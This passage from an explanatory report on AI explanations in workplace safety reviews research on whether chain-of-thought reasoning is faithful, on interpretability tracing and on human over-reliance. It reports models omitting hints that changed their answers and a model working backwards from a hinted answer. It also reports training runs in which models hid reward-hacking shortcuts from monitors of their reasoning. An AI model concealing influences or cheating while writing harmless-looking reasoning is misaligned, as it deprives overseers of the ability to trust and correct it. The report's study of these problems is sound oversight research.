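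Shift length may likewise get a large share of the score because long shifts are common during plant shutdowns, when contractors who don't know the site do most of the work. Shortening the shifts would lower the score but might not prevent any injuries. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, and that these reflect causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which are rarely stated and even more rarely true. Rerunning the model doesn't remove this limit, because it shows what changes the score rather than what causes accidents.

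Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision usually want a justification as well as a cause. Suppose the investigator reruns the model and confirms that a clean gas reading was the main reason the tank scored 12. The reading may have been accurate when the supervisor took it, since the gas was still trapped in the sludge. The investigator can now ask the employer to justify giving so much weight to a reading taken before anyone disturbed the sludge.

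## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

A safety manager who asks a language model why it rated a job as low risk gets fluent reasons within seconds. They are easier to read than a table of SHAP values, which a separate method produces by testing the model. The language model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process checks them against the computation that produced the rating.

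It matters whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer. A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the earlier ones, so the written steps can affect the answer. If the manager asks for a justification afterwards, the new text can't have affected the answer, though it may still be a good argument for the rating.

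Even a chain of thought does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so part of the calculation must have happened outside them. Barez and colleagues say such gaps arise because many parts of the network work at once, often along several routes to the same answer, while a written account can follow only one route at a time.

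Researchers often ignore this problem. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. It found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the computation, and that 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI did so.

### Planted hints

The usual way to test written reasoning is to plant something in the prompt that should not affect the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments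 for the wrong answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that wrong answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

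| What the hint added to the prompt | Answers it changed | Share where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

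The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the difference.

Young got an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen's figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the gap, so it doesn't show that models have become much more candid since Chen's study. The result also depends heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. A second method, which searched for keywords before consulting other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate for the professor hint of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. These experiments consistently find that a model's reasoning can omit something that changed its answer, but they don't give a reliable percentage for how often this happens.

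Requests at work can contain hints like the professor hint. For example, a manager who asks for a hazard assessment might add that the site has always treated the job as low risk. The model may give a low rating and support it with sensible remarks about ventilation and training, without mentioning the manager's opinion.

Young also found that final answers disclosed much less than the reasoning before them. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which goes further than the evidence because final answers are normally short and omit most of the working, though the gap still matters to anyone who sees only the final answer.

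Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. A user who asked only one of the two questions would have no warning that the reasoning was unfaithful.

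### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the main rebuttal in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then ran other tests on the same cases. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In those cases the written reasoning had contributed to the answer, even though it did not mention the hint.

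They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that adopted the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava say this suggests that much apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

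The result of 0.9 with 16 attempts supports the argument less than it seems to. A model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its responses would also reach 0.9, and a safety manager normally reads one response. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in tags or visual markers.

Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of its reasoning false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. For accountability, though, an explanation that leaves out what tipped the decision is little help to an investigator, even if every sentence in it is true.

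### When the model needs its written steps

Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by putting an error in one step of a correct chain of thought, deleting everything after that step and making the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

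| Task | Accuracy without tampering | Ignored the error | Corrected it in writing | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model almost always reached the right answer whatever the written steps contained. On the hard ones, an error in the steps led to a wrong answer about ten times as often. Jia and Mu had planted only numerical errors in the maths problems and only verbal errors in the others, so they also planted numerical errors in some of the hard arithmetic. The model reached a wrong answer in 64.5% of those continuations.

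The last column is the most reliable. How many responses were classified as ignoring an error rather than correcting it depended on the instructions given to the model that classified them. The same pattern appeared in a second model and was weaker in a third, which had learned from a reasoning model. All three are far smaller than the models a safety department would probably use today.

Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning has a structural problem, because the reasoning is uninformative on easy tasks, and on hard ones errors spread before anyone can intervene. The spread of errors is less of a worry for safety documents, which somebody can read before work starts. If a model needs several written steps to calculate how long a fan must run to clear a tank, a reviewer who finds an error in one step has probably found an error in the result. But a general list of confined-space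 hazards is easy for a language model to write, so the accompanying reasoning may have had little effect on the list.

Developers can also use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, even if it is incomplete, by reading it themselves or having another model read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that this can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) agrees that not everything in the reasoning should be taken at face value, but argues that it may contain enough for developers to monitor their models. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds that monitoring is not guaranteed to work even when a task requires written reasoning.

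Monitoring a model is easier than explaining one of its outputs. A developer who watches thousands of runs can learn a lot even if the chain of thought only occasionally shows what influenced the output, while an accident investigator needs the reasons for one particular output. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence that a factor mattered than that other factors didn't. If the manager's opinion appears in the reasoning behind a hazard rating, the employer should take that seriously, but the opinion may have mattered even if it doesn't appear.

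Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards can help in the same limited way. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, found that a monitor did better when it could also read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. A reviewer who asks a model whether it considered gas trapped in sludge might get a useful warning, but the reply would be poor evidence of whether the original rating took the gas into account.

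### Google's accidental experiment

Training can make a model's written reasoning disclose less. Google found an example in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

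The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, even as words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

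Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in the first run. The run with the penalty was small and did not feed into any released model, and at the end its reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts. But the finding fits a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, in which models trained under a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat.

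When a model's written reasoning shows no shortcuts, an employer can't tell whether the model takes few of them or has learned not to mention them. The employer can ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, which the supplier can answer with little effort.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers study the network's computation directly instead of relying on its written reasoning. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and map how these influence each other and the answer. They can then suppress or change a feature to test whether it affects the answer.

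In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features approximated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others did more exact arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method was valid, but the description didn't fully describe what the network had done. The model had presumably learned it from the many texts that explain addition that way.

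A second case is closer to the problem in safety work. The researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, one of which produced 0.8 and led to 4. The internal trace showed that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards to a value that would produce it. A reader could not have learned this from the written steps. A similar trace of a hazard assessment, if one could be made, might show whether the model had started from the hazards or from the rating its user seemed to want.

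Nobody can yet do this kind of tracing routinely. Jia and Mu call it labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Barez and colleagues add that current tools often need a lot of computing power, don't scale to the most advanced models and can be hard even for experts to interpret.

Methods that take less effort also reveal less. One of them uses a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its internal activity. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. The probes seemed to be right 99.9% of the time, but that fell to 75% after the researchers fixed a flaw in how they had labelled the examples. They then generated 11,556 responses while adjusting the model's activity along the direction a probe had found, but this did not reliably change its behaviour. A more elaborate version changed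 the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. A probe can therefore predict what a model will do without identifying the cause.

Researchers are also trying to build networks that are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work on models with most of their connections removed, which makes their circuits easier to identify. These models would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to match their abilities, and that is currently impractical.

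Tracing how a model reached an answer requires access to its internal activity, which employers using a hosted service don't get. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step comes with an encrypted record of the model's internal state and, optionally, a summary. The customer can read only the summary, if there is one. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could hire specialists to trace an answer, but they would probably produce only a partial account of that one answer. Access for outside investigators may not improve by itself. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, warns that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

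### Checking a lockout procedure

An employer can often do without the model's real reasons if somebody finds independent reasons for the document's contents. Suppose the chemical plant uses a language model to draft a lockout procedure for a mixer. Lockout means cutting a machine off from its energy sources before maintenance and locking the controls so that nobody can restart it. Under the draft procedure, the worker must switch off the power, fit a lock and wait five minutes for stored charge to drain. The reason given is that five minutes is enough for a motor drive of this size, with a citation to a section of the manufacturer's manual.

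The explanation adds very little, because the model could have produced the same sentence whether it took the five minutes from the manual, from another machine's procedure or from a tendency to write "five minutes" in such documents.

The citation is more useful because the reviewer can open the manual and check whether the section exists, gives five minutes, and covers the installed drive. If the manual gives fifteen, the draft is wrong, however good its reasoning sounds. If it confirms the five minutes, the reviewer has a reason for the instruction that doesn't depend on the model, even if the model never used the manual.

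Barez and colleagues address the objection that people also misreport their own reasoning. They argue that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against direct evidence such as official documents, while people often use a model's chain of thought without any such check. The reviewer who opens the manual makes that check and can then tell an inspector why the procedure says five minutes. The inspector can also look it up in the manual.

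Checking a draft's citations won't show what the draft leaves out. If the mixer also has a compressed-air line that can move the blades with the power off, and the draft omits it, the reader has no claim about it to check. The model in the Italian study likewise left the alcohol and drug checks off its lists. A model asked why something is missing would give an explanation, but not necessarily the right one. To find the air line, somebody who knows the mixer has to walk around it, list every energy source, and then compare that list with the draft.

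The same goes for judgments that no manual can settle, such as a rating of "low risk". Here the employer can use the planted-hint method, requesting the assessment several times with the manager's opinion in the prompt and several times without it. The repetition is needed because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the rating is usually "low" with the opinion and "medium" without it, the opinion is affecting the result, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

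## Do explanations help people make better safety decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, and the only way to find out is to give people explanations and record what they decide. Researchers have done this with factory workers, radiologists, drone analysts and many others. Some measured whether explanations make people trust a system more, others whether people make better decisions on average, and a smaller number whether people get better at rejecting wrong outputs.

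In safety work, the ability to reject wrong outputs matters most, because employers ask people to review a model's scores in order to catch its mistakes. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from air traffic controllers who watched two types of AI agent direct simulated traffic. The controllers found the explanations somewhat helpful, and seeing how the agents made decisions was an essential foundation for trust. Seeing this may persuade controllers to work with such an agent, but the findings don't show that they would notice when it was about to make a mistake.

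### How accuracy can rise while dangerous errors pass

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct outputs.

Suppose the model at the invented plant gives each of 100 tank jobs a score under 30, the limit for entry. Ninety of the jobs are safe and ten are dangerous. One group of supervisors reviews all 100 with only the score, and a second group reviews them with the score and an explanation.

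| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (safe job goes ahead) | 75 | 88 |
| Right advice rejected (safe job stopped) | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected (dangerous job stopped) | 6 | 3 |
| **Wrong advice accepted (dangerous job goes ahead)** | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 81 | 91 |

The explanation raises accuracy by ten points, because supervisors stop far fewer safe jobs. But they also let crews into seven dangerous tanks instead of four. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the improvement in accuracy, because a needless delay and a gassing each count as one error.

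The numbers are invented, but a recent experiment found the same pattern. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations that included SHAP values, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations.

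| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they had been right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Accepting every verdict would have scored 14 out of 20, or 70%, and people given explanations did little better than that. When the system was wrong, most of those who had first answered correctly abandoned the correct answer after seeing the system's. Participants rated the language model as slightly more useful than the dashboard, although they were worst at resisting errors when they used it.

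Each group had only 19 people, and the participants had experience with AI rather than with protecting drones. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the alerts so that the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A real product might give users better clues. Still, a fall from 57% to 11% is too large to attribute to the small sample.

### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited all the available workers on one shift and had each inspect 200 product images for faults such as missing components. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 and a reference picture of a faultless product, as was ordinary practice at the plant. A random selection of the workers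 also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located a possible defect.

In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heatmaps. The table includes balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases people caught and the share of good cases they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
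|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure and took no longer, at about five seconds an image. Nearly three-quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. Advocates of explanation hope for results like these, which came from real workers doing a copy of their usual task.

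The radiologists' accuracy also rose, but for a different reason. With heatmaps, they accepted more of the AI's correct outputs and so raised fewer false alarms. They found no more lesions than without heatmaps. The share of the AI's mistakes they overruled fell by seven points, which may be chance, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped them catch the AI's errors.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the heatmap against a reference picture. When the heatmap highlights a patch on a circuit board, a worker can look at the same spot in the picture and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to use judgment to interpret a shadow on an X-ray, even when a heatmap marks it precisely. The tank supervisor is worse off than the radiologist, because a panel that attributes the low score to the gas reading doesn't show the sludge.

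### Clinicians shown a biased model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a bad model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. They were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points for clinicians who also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

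The researchers had also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps showed that the models were focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but accuracy did not recover among clinicians who saw them. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that the biased models lowered accuracy more than the standard models raised it.

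Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. They would have to notice the bright patch over the bones, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was guessing from age. The graduate students who spotted snow behind the wolves had studied machine learning and knew that such shortcuts exist. The clinicians worked from vignettes with no lives at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would on a ward, though they would also have had less time there.

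Later reviews of clinical studies have found mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong advice, but in two others they lowered trust in wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

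*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rates about one in six of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap to explain the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. When studies compare explained AI with no AI, a benefit that came from the prediction can easily be attributed to the explanation.

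### Do people and AI do better together?

An employer might hope that a person and a model will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested that hope on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. Each effect is a Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

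People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People who are good at a task can apparently also tell when to overrule the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports the same kind of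 loss among baggage screeners, including expert ones.

These results don't justify removing a plant's supervisor. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and a supervisor can look into a tank, unlike a participant who sees only the model's inputs.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Berger and colleagues returned to the same 74 papers and split the experiments with explanations by whether participants got feedback. Human–AI teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, when there was no feedback (g = −0.31). They tended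 to do better when there was feedback (g = 0.30), though that estimate rests on 24 effects and its margin of error includes zero. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

The idea is plausible because people learn from feedback which explanations to distrust, but safety work provides very little feedback. If a supervisor approves entry to a dangerous tank, the crew will usually come out unharmed, and the supervisor will count the score as correct. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

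### Fluent answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and clickable sources.

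| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the wrong answers more often than the right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the agreement rates mean little outside the study. The differences between rows are more useful. An explanation made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

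Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Participants rejected 37% of wrong answers when they clicked and 24% when they didn't, though people who click may simply be more careful. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a language model's citations often are not. Someone reviewing an AI-drafted lockout procedure should therefore open the manual before reading the model's reasons.

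Professionals are vulnerable too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

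The trial doesn't isolate over-reliance as fully as its title implies. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, so part of the gap between the groups comes from help that the other doctors didn't get. A third group with no AI would have shown whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to make the AI's errors harmless.

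### Why people accept wrong outputs

Time pressure is the most obvious cause of over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found it particularly where time was short or explanations were highly reassuring. Relying on the AI can be sensible for someone in a hurry, but it becomes a problem when the output is wrong. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse, and relying on the AI brought them back up to the level of colleagues with no limit.

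People also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content. Readers without the time or knowledge to examine an argument judge it by its fluency, and language models write fluently. A wrong answer is more dangerous when its explanation is consistent. Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself.

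*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that explanations also steer attention. They describe the problem in the model's terms, and a person under pressure then looks for evidence that fits. A supervisor who reads that the score is low because the gas reading is clean will probably check the gas reading, confirm that it is clean, and never consider the sludge.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. This is a problem for anyone who has to act on a risk score that comes without an explanation, since such a score is hard to check.

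A good track record also encourages people to defer to an AI system. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise helped, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it.

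Over time, people may lose the skill they need to notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion* also discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI came into routine use, the rate at which these doctors found precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* calls the evidence on lost skill scarce. Explanations could speed up the loss. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, participants who received correct advice with incorrect explanations learned flawed ways of reasoning, which hurt their performance after the AI was gone.

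### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most popular proposal is to make people decide before they see the AI's output. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three versions on people comparing photographs of faces, and none significantly improved overall performance. People who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it when they were unsure, and then followed it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. One clinical study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found better results when the AI's recommendation came first. In the drone experiment, participants recorded a decision before they used the explanations, and most still abandoned correct answers.

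Deciding first is still worthwhile at a plant because it can leave a record of the supervisor's own judgment, a benefit these experiments didn't measure. If he writes down the tank's last contents and his view of the risk before the score appears, an inspector can later see what he knew and whether the score changed his mind.

Showing the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found two clinical studies. In one, certainty figures improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Showing uncertainty works worst when the AI is confident and wrong, which may well happen with a tank of gassy sludge if the model's training data included no such tanks.

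General warnings seem weak. In an experiment reported in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, telling people to question every AI suggestion did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Specific information looks more promising than either. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that people performed better once they knew where the AI was weak. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every job, and people soon stop noticing it. A supervisor who is told "This model was never tested on tanks with residue" knows when to be suspicious.

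The best recent trial of a remedy for automation bias with language models tested cues about which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors trained in AI work through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, as well as a traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models beside each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

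The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light produced the effect. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They might easily detect a mistake that a researcher had planted in ChatGPT's answer but miss the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, since language models learn from much the same text. A green light on a shared mistake would give people more reason to trust a wrong answer.

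### What a reviewer's signature is worth

Many employers answer worries about opaque AI by requiring a person to sign off on its output. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that current policies rely heavily on human oversight, although research cannot yet give a clear picture of the conditions under which it works. How much protection a signature provides depends on how often the signer rejects a wrong output:

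dangerous approvals = N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of jobs that the model scores as safe, e is the share of those scores that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong scores that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the model scores 1,000 jobs a year as safe at one plant, and 1% of those scores are wrong. With no reviewer, ten dangerous jobs go ahead. If the reviewer catches errors as often as the Siemens workers with heatmaps did (d = 0.969), the expected number falls to 0.3. At the rate of the radiologists with heatmaps (d = 0.508), it is about five. The signed permits look identical in all three cases.

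A plant can't use either figure, because its supervisors do a different task. To estimate its own, it can take past jobs whose hidden dangers later came to light, attach the model's mistaken low scores, mix them with ordinary jobs, and ask supervisors to review them all on paper. If they stop six of 20 dangerous jobs, d is about 0.3. This estimate will probably be too high, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. An explanation panel is worth buying only if it raises d. Telling supervisors the answers afterwards would also give them feedback they don't get in their daily work.

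If d turns out to be low, asking supervisors to try harder is unlikely to help much. They need something to check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a record of the tank's last contents or a sample of the sludge. Without that, an inspector can see from the signature who approved the job, but the signature is very weak evidence that anyone established the tank was safe.

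## What do model documents tell the people who use a system?

The supplier could have warned the supervisor in one sentence that nobody had tested the plant's model on tanks with residue. Researchers have designed standard documents for recording such facts. The best known are the datasheet, the model card and the system card.

### What each document contains

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in a paper first circulated in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet of operating limits. The people who assembled a dataset answer a list of questions, such as why they collected it, what is missing, how they cleaned and labelled the records, which uses they advise against and who maintains it now. Orr found that such answers can give a tidier picture than the facts support.

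Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with the model card, a short document written by the model's developer. It has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. "Factors" are the groups of people, instruments and conditions that might change how well the model works. Mitchell's team wanted developers to report results separately for each group, instrument and condition, because a model can do well on average and still fail for one group.

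A system card covers the finished product, including the instructions and filters around the model, the screen the user sees and the points where a person can step in. The term has no settled meaning, though, and large AI companies use it for the long safety reports they publish with a new model. Those reports cover the model and the company's own safeguards, but not the products other firms build on it.

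| Document | Who writes it | Question it could answer after the tank accident |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The team that assembled the training data | Did the records include tanks with sludge? |
| Model card | The model's developer | Had anyone tested the model on such tanks, and did the supplier advise against this use? |
| System card | The company that sells the finished product | What did the supervisor see beside the score, and what was supposed to stop a bad one? |

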